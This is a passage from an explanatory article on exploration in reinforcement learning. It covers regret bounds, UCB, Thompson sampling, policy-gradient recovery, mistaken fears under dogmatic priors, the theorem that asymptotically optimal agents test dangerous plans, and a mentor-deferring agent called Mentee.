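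Singh and colleagues also give a Boltzmann schedule that is GLIE. It sets the temperature in a state to C / ln n, where n is the number of visits to the state and C is the gap between its highest and lowest action values. The worst action's weight is then 1/n times the best action's, so with K actions its probability is at least 1/(Kn). The sum of these probabilities over all visits is therefore infinite.

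Under this schedule, the agent keeps choosing middling actions for a long time because the worst action determines the temperature for all the others. In the ten-action example, C is 11, so the temperature is still about 0.8 after a million visits. By then the −10 action has a probability of 3 in 10 million, and the agent has taken it fewer than three times on average. But the eight middling actions are only 1 unit below the best, and the agent still picks one of them 69% of the time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that in some problems, losses under this schedule grow almost in proportion to time.

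If exploration never fades, an agent may learn to avoid states where exploring is dangerous. This happens in SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates from the value of the action the agent actually takes next, not the highest-valued one. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, in which one choice leads to a state that contains a heavily penalized action. Without exploration, that choice is better, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9. If half the agent's actions are exploratory, it will sometimes take the penalized action by accident, and the other choice becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. A SARSA agent that keeps exploring will therefore visit that state less often, and so try the penalized action less often. With GLIE exploration, which fades over time, this effect fades too, and Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA converges to the best policy.

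These proofs assume that the agent stores values in a table, with one entry for each action in each state, and that it can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. Even where these assumptions hold, the proofs don't limit how long convergence can take. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call guarantees of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms".

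### The fewest tries a good learner can make

An agent could meet the GLIE conditions while trying a bad action very few times. In the 1950s, Robbins proposed a rule for two actions that needs no randomness. The designer fixes two sparse lists of decisions in advance, one for each action. The agent takes an action at every decision on that action's list, whatever its estimated value, and at all other decisions takes the action with the better average. If the list for an action is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the rule forces only 20 tries of it in the first million decisions.

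Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, answered this for bandits. They measured performance by regret, the total reward that an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Regret equals each action's true value gap times the expected number of tries, summed over all actions. They proved that for any learner that does well in every problem of a given class, the expected number of tries of an inferior action must eventually grow at least as fast as

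ln T / D

where T is the number of decisions and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much a single reward reveals on average. More exactly, D is the average logarithm of the factor by which one reward from the action favours the truth over a rival hypothesis, according to which the action is as good as the best one. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, D = gap² / 2σ², so the minimum is

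2σ² ln T / gap²

The argument depends on a hypothetical second world in which the action that looks bad is slightly better than all the others. Suppose the agent gives up on the action after N poor results. In the second world, results that misleading would occur with probability about e^(−N × D), and the agent would then miss out on the better action for nearly all of its T decisions. Its expected losses there are small only if e^(−N × D) × T is small, so N must be at least about (ln T) / D. The agent can't tell in advance which world it is in, so it must try the action at least about that many times even if the action really is bad.

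The table gives this minimum for rewards with a standard deviation of 1, with the formula taken at face value.

| Value gap | Tries in a million decisions | Tries in a trillion decisions | Longer run needed for one more try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111 | 221 | 1.13 times as long |
| 1 | 28 | 55 | 1.6 times as long |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 90 times as long |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ times as long |

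With a gap of 11, as in the ten-action example, the formula gives one try after about 1.9 × 10²⁶ decisions and two after about 3.5 × 10⁵². The number of tries grows without limit, so a good learner that runs forever takes the action infinitely often. But no physical agent would run long enough to make the second try.

The numbers are very different when a single result is weak evidence. Suppose the kitchen robot's burner is on half the time, so that reaching for the stove earns +2 or −10 with equal probability. The average is −4, which is 5 units worse than the cupboard's +1. The stove would be the better choice only if the burner were on less than one morning in twelve. A single morning is weak evidence of whether the burner is on half the time or a twelfth of the time, so D is only 0.59. By the same reasoning, a good learner would reach for the stove about 16 times in 10,000 mornings and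 burn itself about eight times.

Lai and Robbins derived the bound by assuming that each action's rewards are independent and come from a fixed distribution, that this distribution belongs to a known family with one unknown parameter, and that the family always contains a distribution slightly better than the current best. They also assumed that the learner's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every problem in the class. Without this last condition there would be no minimum, because an agent that always takes action 1 has no regret in problems where action 1 is best.

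*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves the bound without requiring a one-parameter family. In this version, the bound disappears if no distribution in the class could beat the best action. For example, if rewards cannot exceed 1 and one action always gives a reward of 1, the agent cannot gain by trying another. A Thompson agent whose prior rules out good values for an action is in a similar position, except that its prior may be wrong.

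Garivier and colleagues also warn that the formula describes only the last of three phases. At first, a reasonable learner takes all the actions about equally often, because it has too little data to tell them apart. The differences become visible during a transition phase, and the logarithmic phase begins after that. If there are many actions, the learner may never reach the logarithmic phase in practice. The length of the first phase depends on D. With a gap of 0.1 and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, D is 0.005, and a learner that never does worse than random choice must take each of ten actions at least half as often as it would under equal sampling over the first 25 decisions. With a gap of 11, there is effectively no such phase, because one reward is enough to tell the actions apart.

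The bound can also be misleading over long runs. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling 500 times on six slot machines with payoff probabilities between 0.5% and 5%, and its regret stayed below the supposed minimum over any horizon they could show. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds only in the limit, but the numbers in the table are therefore a guide to growth and not a strict minimum for a run of a million decisions.

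### Guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling

Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that reaches their minimum. The rule compares the leader, which is the action with the best average so far, to each other action in turn. It takes the other action only if an upper confidence bound on that action's value is at least the leader's average. For normal rewards this bound is essentially the average plus σ√(2 ln t / n), the same as the UCB index in the ten-action example, so the first return under UCB, after 1.9 × 10²⁶ decisions, matches the factor in the last row of the table.

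Auer and colleagues proved that the simpler UCB1 rule also keeps tries logarithmic, and that this holds at every point in the run, not only in the limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected number of tries of an inferior action after T decisions is at most

8 ln T / gap² + 1 + π²/3

If two slot machines pay 1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%, UCB1 pulls the worse machine at most 446 times on average in a million pulls. That limit is about 18 times the 25 pulls that the Lai-Robbins formula gives for the best possible rule. Constant epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 would pull the worse machine 25,000 times.

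Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite Agrawal and Goyal's result that a version using normal distributions tries an inferior action a number of times that grows at most in proportion to ln(T × gap²) / gap². The result requires that extreme rewards be no more common than under a normal distribution of known width.

These limits on the number of tries don't show whether the tries ever end, but the extended Borel-Cantelli lemma shows that they never do for a Thompson agent with normal distributions. If the agent stopped trying the −10 action, its posterior for that action would stay the same forever, and so would its chance of drawing a value above 1 from that posterior. However small that chance is, its sum over endless decisions is infinite, so the agent would be certain to try the action again. In the ten-action example, the chance after one visit is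 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸, so the average wait is about 5 × 10²⁷ decisions.

### Boltzmann exploration that cools too fast

To get a similarly low number of tries from Boltzmann exploration, a designer has to lower the temperature over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the usual way of lowering it cannot work in general. They consider two actions and schedules in which the temperature only falls.

Even an agent that knew both values exactly would take the worse action too often unless the temperature fell at least as fast as gap / ln t. But an agent that is still learning can permanently stop taking the better action if the temperature falls faster than 1 / (2 ln t). For any gap below one half, a temperature that falls fast enough to meet the first condition also falls fast enough to create this risk.

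Their example of a lost action has the same structure as the hot stove effect. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 or 0 and is better on average, for instance because it pays 1 in 60% of tries. Suppose the agent tries each action once, the better one pays 0, and the temperature from then on is 1 / (3 ln t). The chance of going back to the better action at decision t is then 1 / (1 + t^1.5). The sum of these chances over all later decisions is finite, so the agent may never go back, and the probability that it never does is about 29%. Since the better action pays 0 on the first try in 40% of runs, at least 12% of agents settle permanently on the worse action after a single bad result.

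Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule that avoids both problems, but the designer must know the gap and the length of the run in advance. The agent keeps the temperature at 1 for an initial period, then lowers it sharply. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million decisions, the initial period in their theorem lasts about 120,000 decisions. During that period, the agent takes the worse action 47.5% of the time. They conclude that standard Boltzmann exploration limits regret no more effectively than epsilon-greedy.

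Their modified version, in which the random noise on each estimate shrinks as the action is tried more often, does not require such knowledge. The number of times it tries an inferior action grows at most with the square of ln T, somewhat faster than under UCB. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) gets close to logarithmic growth by inserting periods of pure exploration between the Boltzmann phases.

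### Why policy gradients recover slowly

A policy gradient agent stores no values, so its chance of returning to an action depends on how its updates change the action's probability. In the simplest case, the gradient bandit, the agent keeps a score for every action and chooses action a with a probability π(a), which comes from the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 1 with scores in place of values. This rule is also known as softmax. After taking an action and receiving reward R, the agent raises that action's score by η × R × (1 − its probability), where η is the learning rate. It lowers every other action's score by η × R × that action's own probability. (If R is negative, the changes are reversed.)

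To find the average effect on one action's score, let r(a) be the action's average reward and V the average reward under the current policy. The agent takes action a with probability π(a), which contributes η × π(a) × r(a) to the score. The subtractions, averaged over all the actions it might take, amount to η × π(a) × V. The expected push on the score is therefore

η × π(a) × (r(a) − V)

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than what the agent currently does. Because the push is also multiplied by π(a), a rare action gets almost no push even if its advantage is large. The agent learns about the action only by sampling it.

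Suppose there are two actions, the better one is worth 1 more than the other, and η is 0.1. If the better action has a probability of 50%, its score is expected to rise by 0.025 per decision. At 1%, the expected rise is about 0.001. Ignoring random fluctuations, the better action needs about 540 decisions to rise from 1% to 50%, about 5,100 from 0.1%, and about 5 million from one in a million. The recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability.

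The kitchen robot gets an average reward of 1.4 from the stove and 1 from the cupboard. If bad luck has lowered its probability of reaching for the stove to 0.26% and the learning rate is 0.1, the robot takes about 5,000 mornings, or nearly 14 years, to recover.

The same slowdown keeps the agent trying a truly bad action, because the action's score falls more slowly as the action becomes rarer. In the two-action example with a gap of 1, the worse action's probability falls roughly as 5/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent never quite stops taking the worse action. It does so roughly 70 times in a million decisions, which is more than the 28 in the table but far fewer than under constant epsilon-greedy.

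Other policy-based rules do stop trying the action. Under the linear reward-inaction algorithm, every success at the cupboard cuts the probability of reaching for the stove by the same fraction. If that fraction is 10% and the probability is now 0.26%, the next probabilities are 0.23%, 0.21% and so on. The whole series sums to 2.6%, so as long as the robot keeps succeeding at the cupboard, the chance that it ever reaches for the stove again is at most 2.6%. A gradient bandit whose probability stayed at 0.26% would reach for the stove again after about 400 mornings on average.

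A designer can remove the slowdown by dividing each update by the probability of the action taken, as in some versions of the natural policy gradient. A rare action then gets a large update whenever the agent samples it. But this can make the agent commit too early. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.7, and the agent happens to start with the worse one. Because the reward is positive, the worse action's score rises by at least 0.7η each time the agent takes it. After the agent has taken it n times in a row, the better action's chance is at most e^(−0.7ηn). These chances shrink geometrically and have a finite sum, so some agents never take the better action.

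Whether a single run gets stuck can depend on the baseline, a number that the agent subtracts from every reward before updating. With a baseline of 0.85, choosing the action that pays 0.7 lowers that action's score, and the agent moves towards the other one. The baseline can have this effect on a single run even though it doesn't change the average update to the policy.

The ordinary gradient bandit is safer in this respect, because its updates shrink as it becomes more certain. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that this bandit converges to the best action at any constant learning rate, and that its average loss per decision over T decisions eventually falls in proportion to ln T / T. The only earlier guarantee for a constant rate required the rate to be very small, below about 0.00007 with four actions, a reward gap of 0.15 and rewards between −1 and 1. At that rate, an action that is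 better than its only competitor by 0.15 would need about 5 million decisions for its probability to rise from 1% to 50%.

However, a larger learning rate does not always speed up learning. *Small steps no more* reports ten runs at each of several rates. Larger rates led to more variation between runs and to longer plateaus, periods in which the agent hardly improved. The paper leaves open why the plateaus were longer. Its guarantee means that the agent cannot stay on a plateau forever, but it does not limit how long a plateau can last.

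### Minimum probabilities set by designers

A designer who wants an agent to keep trying every option can simply set a minimum probability. Medical treatment has long been a motivating case for bandit theory, and Lai and Robbins called clinical trials a "more worthy setting" than slot machines. In adaptive health trials that use Thompson sampling, designers sometimes clip its probabilities so that no option falls below a fixed floor. With two options, such as sending a patient a reminder or not, and a floor of 10%, the rule is

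probability of sending = Thompson probability, but at least 10% and at most 90%

With this floor, the number of tries again grows in proportion to time, as it does under constant epsilon-greedy. In a trial with 500 decisions per patient, each option gets at least 50 tries on average, even one the agent rates as almost certainly worse. Without the floor, a Thompson sampling agent might choose that option only once or twice.

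One reason for a floor is that people will want to analyse the data afterwards. To estimate what would have happened under a different policy, statisticians commonly weight each result by one over the chosen option's probability. With a floor of 10%, no result counts more than ten times. Without a floor, a result from an option with a probability of one in 10,000 would count 10,000 times and could outweigh all the others. More tries also make the comparison more precise, since an average over 50 results typically has about a seventh of the error of a single result.

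A floor on the probability of trying each action also helps if the actions change in value. A reminder that annoys a patient in the first week may be useful after the patient's routine changes, but an agent that has stopped sending reminders would not find out. Singh and colleagues describe this tradeoff for exploration in general, saying that an agent that explores persistently can keep adapting forever but its behaviour never becomes fully optimal.

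A floor on an action's probability reduces expected reward by at least the floor times the value gap at every decision. If an unwanted reminder lowers reward by 0.1 units, a 10% floor reduces expected reward by 0.01 units per decision, or 5 units over 500 decisions. For an option with a gap of 11, the same floor would reduce it by 550 units, so before the trial starts, designers have to exclude options that could do serious harm.

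## Mistaken fears and irreversible harm in theory

Excluding an option protects patients only if the option is harmful. Designers can be wrong about that, and so can a learning agent that has stopped trying an action. An agent that undervalues an action loses reward for as long as it avoids the action, but trying it again to check causes harm if the low value is correct, and that harm is sometimes permanent.

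### Why underestimates last

Under the hot stove effect, an agent corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it stops trying the actions that it underrates.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one whose rewards average 2, with a standard deviation of 5. It tries the risky action once and from then on takes whichever action has the higher average so far. If the risky action's rewards follow a normal distribution, the first one is negative 34% of the time. In those cases, the agent never tries the risky action again and loses an average of 2 per decision. Its estimate of the risky action's value stays at that first reward, which averages −3.3 in these cases, although the true value is +2.

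An agent can abandon the better action even after a good first result. If it gets +1 and then −4, its average for that action is −1.5, and it stops choosing it. About 55% of agents eventually see their average fall below zero and abandon the better action.

If the risky action's true average reward is −2, its first reward is positive 34% of the time, and agents that get a positive first reward overrate the action. But they keep choosing it until their average reward from it falls below zero. No agent therefore stays with the action forever when it is bad, whereas more than half give it up when it is good.

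The problem shrinks if the agent tries an action more times before judging it. After ten tries of the action worth +2, the chance of a negative average is 10%, and after a hundred it is about 3 in 100,000. The problem disappears if, when the agent chooses the safe action, it can still see the reward the risky one would have given, for example by watching another robot use the stove.

The effect persists when the agent has a prior. Suppose its prior for the risky action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so that the prior and the first reward count equally. The posterior mean is then negative whenever the first reward is below −1, which happens 27% of the time. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that myopic Bayesian agents, which choose actions only for their immediate reward, can fail to learn. The result holds even if the agents start with different beliefs, as long as none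 of those beliefs is too strong.

### A fear that obedience never contradicts

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected total of discounted reward. Unlike a myopic agent, it accounts for the value of information, which is the reward it could gain later from what it learns. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what ideal Bayesian reasoning can achieve with a given prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some priors make AIXI follow an arbitrary rule because it expects less reward if it deviates.

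They call such a prior "dogmatic" and build it as follows, with all rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always fetching the pan from the cupboard.
2. Take an ordinary prior that covers every computable environment.
3. Add one more environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
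4. Give the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number (unrelated to the epsilon of epsilon-greedy).

As long as the agent obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the posterior probability of hell stays at 1 / (1 + ε), or about 99% if ε is 0.01.

Deviating is worth 0 if the hell environment is real and at most 1 if it is not, so

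value of deviating ≤ ε / (1 + ε) < ε

Obeying has the same value under both hypotheses, so the agent will obey whenever it expects obeying to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, a robot that expects the cupboard to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward will never reach for the stove, even if the stove would earn twice as much. A single non-zero reward after a deviation would refute the hell hypothesis, but the robot never deviates, so it never receives that evidence.

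The agent deviates from the chosen policy only if its expected reward from following it becomes very low. Suppose it would expect the best alternative to earn 0.5 if there were no risk of hell. With a 99% chance of hell, it values that alternative at about 0.005, so it deviates once it expects less than that from obeying.

Because step 1 allows any computable policy, a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate any such policy as closely as desired. Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where changing the universal prior changes the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees what happens next whether or not its prediction was right, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI therefore learns to predict those results correctly but not, in general, the results of actions it does not take.

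It is debatable how likely such a fear is under a less contrived prior. The essay *Musings on Exploration* gives reasons to doubt that it would be a problem in practice. Universal priors usually give less weight to complicated hypotheses, and a special law that applies only when the agent takes one particular action adds complexity. If the law takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis's prior weight falls by a factor of about a million, and it could then deter the agent only from very small gains. The essay also argues that an agent can study most real dangers without triggering them. For example, small nuclear tests give evidence about what a full arsenal would do.

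A commenter on the essay replied that a prior also contains simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical moment and then fail, so earlier evidence cannot rule them out. The theorem does not settle this dispute, because it shows that Bayesian reasoning alone may not rid an agent of a false fear but does not show that a sensible prior would produce one.

### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

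Even with a mild prior, a Bayesian agent may reasonably decide never to try an action again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other action either yields 0 forever or yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the action yielding 0 forever, 1/4 to it yielding 1 from step 0, 1/12 to it yielding 1 from step 1, 1/24 from step 2, and so on.

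Each later step counts for 10% less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues scale values so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 0 and then, after a failure, always takes the safe one, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore at the start.

Now suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every starting point up to step 100, and the chance that the action will ever pay is now 1/103. Another try, at any later time, has a value of at most

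(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455

Since this is less than 0.5, the agent never tries the action again. By the same calculation, the agent never retries after a failure at step 8 or later, so it fails at most nine times in total. With a discount of 1% per step instead of 10%, the agent could find another try worthwhile after a failure at any step up to 97, but it also stops eventually.

If the action becomes rewarding at step 1,000, the agent receives half the reward it could from then on. But it has not reasoned badly, because it considered that possibility, found it too unlikely to justify checking, and had no evidence that would have changed that judgment. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring like this when exploration is dangerous.

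### Wolves on rare days

Some researchers want the stronger property that the agent eventually acts well whichever of its hypotheses is true. Scott Garrabrant's essay *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* explains why this is hard to achieve. In its example, an agent chooses one action a day to maximize that day's reward. One of its hypotheses is true, and another differs only in predicting that wolves will eat the agent if it takes action A. If the agent gives the wolf hypothesis enough probability, it never takes A and never finds out that there are no wolves.

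An agent that explores randomly at a constant rate would learn the truth, but it would keep acting randomly forever. Letting the rate fall, for example to 1/n on day n, makes random actions rarer but can keep the agent from learning the truth, as Garrabrant shows. Suppose the wolf hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and A is in fact the best action on those days. The agent then learns nothing about the wolves by taking A on any other day.

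If there are two actions and the agent explores by picking one at random, its chance of exploring A on day n is 1/(2n). Over the days in question, these chances add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The sum is finite, so the agent explores A only finitely often on those days, which are rare and may be the ones that matter most. About 29% of such agents never explore A on those days, and one that has not done so by day 1,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of ever doing so.

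Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by counting visits to each state separately, but that requires a fixed list of states. Here, the designer would need a separate state for days that are powers of two, and for every other pattern of days on which wolves might appear. Slowing the decay doesn't solve the problem in general either, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an epsilon-greedy agent with a slower schedule can still miss even rarer events.

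A Thompson sampling agent does find out that the wolf hypothesis is false, because it sometimes draws the true hypothesis and acts on it. Suppose the wolf hypothesis has a probability of 90% and the true hypothesis has 10%. On each of the critical days, the agent has a 10% chance of drawing the true one. If it does, it takes A, meets no wolves and permanently discards the wolf hypothesis. The agent explores only when its hypotheses disagree about what to do, so the share of days on which it explores falls towards zero.

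This can still take a very long time. The wolf hypothesis has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten critical days, which end on day 512, and a 4% chance of surviving the first thirty, which end on day 536,870,912.

The example also makes a wolf attack less serious than in reality. Because the agent optimizes each day's reward separately and always returns the next morning, an attack lowers only that day's reward. If the wolves were real, the same agent would still have a 10% chance of taking A on each critical day until the first attack, because Thompson sampling doesn't distinguish a false fear from a true one before testing it.

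### Thompson sampling beyond bandits

Garrabrant's result is for a simple model, but a similar one holds for agents that plan ahead. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) considers any countable collection of environments that includes the true one. These environments may have traps, hidden information and rules that change over time. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for it for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, and then draws again. The paper proves that the expected difference between the best achievable value and the agent's own value shrinks to zero.

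*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the result by sorting the environments that the agent might draw:

- In some, the best policy is also nearly best in the real environment, so drawing one of them does no harm.
- Others promise more reward than the real environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, the results are disappointing, and its probability falls.
- The rest promise less than the real environment can give. Acting on one of these may never contradict it. But when the agent draws an environment of the first kind, the rewards tend to be higher than the pessimistic environments predicted, and their probability falls too.

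A mistaken fear belongs to the last group. A Thompson sampling agent loses the fear because it sometimes acts on a hypothesis in which the feared action is good, whereas an agent that always followed its most probable hypothesis could keep the fear forever.

The theorem still allows infinitely many tests that lose reward. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a detour might become worthwhile after some unknown time but never does. Infinitely many possible times always remain, so the agent keeps trying the detour forever. The same would happen in the example with the safe 0.5. After a failure at step 100, each draw has at most a 1 in 103 chance of making the Thompson agent try the other action again, but that chance does not shrink to zero, so the agent eventually tries it again, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent would have stopped.

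A commenter on Garrabrant's essay gave an example in which this persistence is plainly wasteful. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each turn, the agent can either guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if right and 1 if wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9. So that guessing teaches the agent nothing extra, the commenter suggests letting it also test a combination when it passes. At the start, a guess earns about 1.00001 on average, so passing is far better.

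A Thompson agent never passes, because whichever combination it draws, the best action in that world is to enter it. It needs about 500,000 guesses on average to open the lock and gives up about 4 million units in the process. It would pass if its designer treated the combination as a random outcome within a single hypothesis rather than as a million separate hypotheses, so its behaviour depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty into hypotheses. Garrabrant replied that he knew of no principle that forces this choice, but that Thompson sampling has good long-run guarantees.

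Leike and colleagues describe a similar case with slot machines. The agent knows that one machine pays slightly less than 1. Among the other machines, one pays exactly 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the known machine pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others, an agent that always uses the known machine earns 10 units less over 1,000 pulls than it would have earned from the best machine, while Thompson sampling earns about 500 less.

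In other problems, Thompson sampling explores too little. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues note in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the most efficient way to learn is sometimes to take an action that is certainly not the best. For example, the kitchen robot could spend one morning reading the stove's manual, which earns no reward but teaches it how to tell when the burner is on. Reading the manual is not the most rewarding action for that morning in any possible world, so a robot that samples a world and takes the best action for that world will not read it. UCB-style rules have the same weakness. An agent that calculates the value of information might read the manual even though it expects little reward that morning.

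### When exploring changes the result

In the cases so far, an exploratory action has had the same effect as a deliberate one. If the environment responds differently to the two, exploration can create a mistaken fear.

*Musings on Exploration* describes the Troll Bridge thought experiment. Staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing it is worth 1, but if the agent crosses as a random exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses only when it explores therefore gets 0 every time and concludes that crossing is bad, although a deliberate crossing would be safe. The essay describes variants that defeat UCB-style bonuses and explicit rewards for information, but it treats the setup as unfair because it attacks the ability to run randomized trials. It suggests that Thompson sampling might escape the problem because it has no separate exploration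 step. A commenter objected that Thompson sampling still randomizes, and the author conceded that a troll could react whenever the agent crosses without currently ranking crossing highest.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example of the opposite error. A candidate for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. If the candidate steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may fail to predict it or may excuse it as a one-off. The candidate could then learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though the interviewer would recognize and reject a habitual thief.

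An agent that knows how it usually behaves can also acquire a fear without any experience. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It can imagine going right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do badly in many other ways. So it expects going right to end badly and goes left, whatever is on the right. Exploration can correct this only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory trips as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones.

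### Why guaranteed learning ends in destruction

An agent that is certain to lose every mistaken fear must also be willing to test the correct ones. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about what this leads to. It concerns agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal", which means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the agent's value gets ever closer to the best value it could still achieve. (The last words matter. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no other behaviour would do better from there.)

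The theorem also assumes there is no heaven, meaning no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event has probability 1 of either happening or becoming inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain minimum probability. Suppose the event is the kitchen robot's destruction, and the plan is to reach into the flame and hold still for ten seconds. If the robot keeps encountering a lit burner, and the plan would have a 1% chance of destroying it each time, destruction stays accessible. The theorem then implies that the robot will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of this ability incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly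 lose every opportunity to destroy itself without also losing the ability to do much else.

The proof turns the dogmatic prior upside down. Where that prior imagined hell after a deviation, the proof imagines heaven after one more try:

1. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only 50 times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one except that the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever.
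3. The agent never makes that attempt, so everything it observes is the same in both environments.
4. In the second environment, its value stays below the maximum of 1 even though a value of 1 is always within reach. This contradicts the assumption that it approaches the best value in every computable environment.

The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often, and the same argument applies to every other plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 4 in 100,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

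Cohen and colleagues also prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, provided that the dangerous opportunity recurs in at least a fixed share of steps. They report that three existing agents designed to learn in general environments, including the Thompson agent, try everything even without the no-heaven assumption. Leike and colleagues had already described the dilemma informally: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal".

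In these proofs the agent tries the dangerous plan deliberately. It may value the plan as very bad and still have to try it again, because past failures can never prove that the next attempt will not bring a high reward. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not test it, and he realized then, before he knew the term, that he could not be asymptotically optimal.

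The theorem has little bearing on agents in use today. Its conclusion depends on a guarantee that covers every computable environment, which ordinary epsilon-greedy and UCB agents do not have. It also gives no timescale, so destruction could come after a thousand steps or after more steps than any machine will ever take. A constant-epsilon agent does eventually carry out every plan, simply because it keeps acting at random. But with ten actions and an epsilon of 0.05, the chance that random picks alone produce a particular sequence of five unattractive actions is about 1 in 320 billion each time. At one decision per second, the average wait would be about 10,000 years. If a single wrong action were enough to cause harm, the agent would take it every few minutes.

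The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. If the agent knows that a tenth burn will do the same as the first nine, it has no reason to test whether that burn leads to heaven. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling performs well in the long run when the environment allows recovery, which means roughly that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still regain most of the value. Many guarantees in bandit theory depend on a similar assumption, that a bad pull never affects the next one.

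The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent accepts that it may be wrong. Another comment on *Musings on Exploration* gives an example of why this can be sensible. Action A leads to permanent bliss with a probability of 70% and to permanent misery with 30%, while action B leads to each with 50%. If the outcomes are truly random, A is the better choice. If hidden facts instead fix each outcome in advance, A is a trap in some possible worlds, and no agent can guarantee that it will do well in all of them. A is still the better choice, because the agent has the same information in both cases.

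*Musings on Exploration* reaches a similar conclusion about forced exploration, arguing that an agent should explore only if it believes that the action is not an irreversible trap and that what it learns will be worth the loss. Random exploration could include launching a nuclear arsenal or flying an aircraft downwards when it is near the ground. The weakness of this position is that the agent's safety depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior could also make it avoid harmless actions.

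### Letting someone else explore

If an agent can't rely on a prior or on random testing, it can learn from someone who already knows which actions are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. To gather information, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon, and observes what happens.

Mentee keeps a posterior over possible environments and over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it calculates how much it expects this posterior to change if the mentor takes over for various lengths of time. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it does not defer, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

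Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning substantial amounts forever. Once watching the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and it will not persist with anything worse. (The proof requires that the agent does not look ever further into the future as time passes.)

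Mentee was tested in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and dispensers that sometimes gave a reward of 1. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. In 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and more than all three agents designed for general learning, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

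Mentee is guaranteed to be safe only when it explores. While pursuing reward, it can still enter a trap if it has generalized wrongly from what it has seen. It also inherits some of the mentor's ignorance. If a pilot avoids a manoeuvre out of mistaken fear, Mentee will not learn from watching that pilot that the manoeuvre is harmless. The theorem guarantees only that Mentee will perform at the mentor's level, which may be below the best possible.

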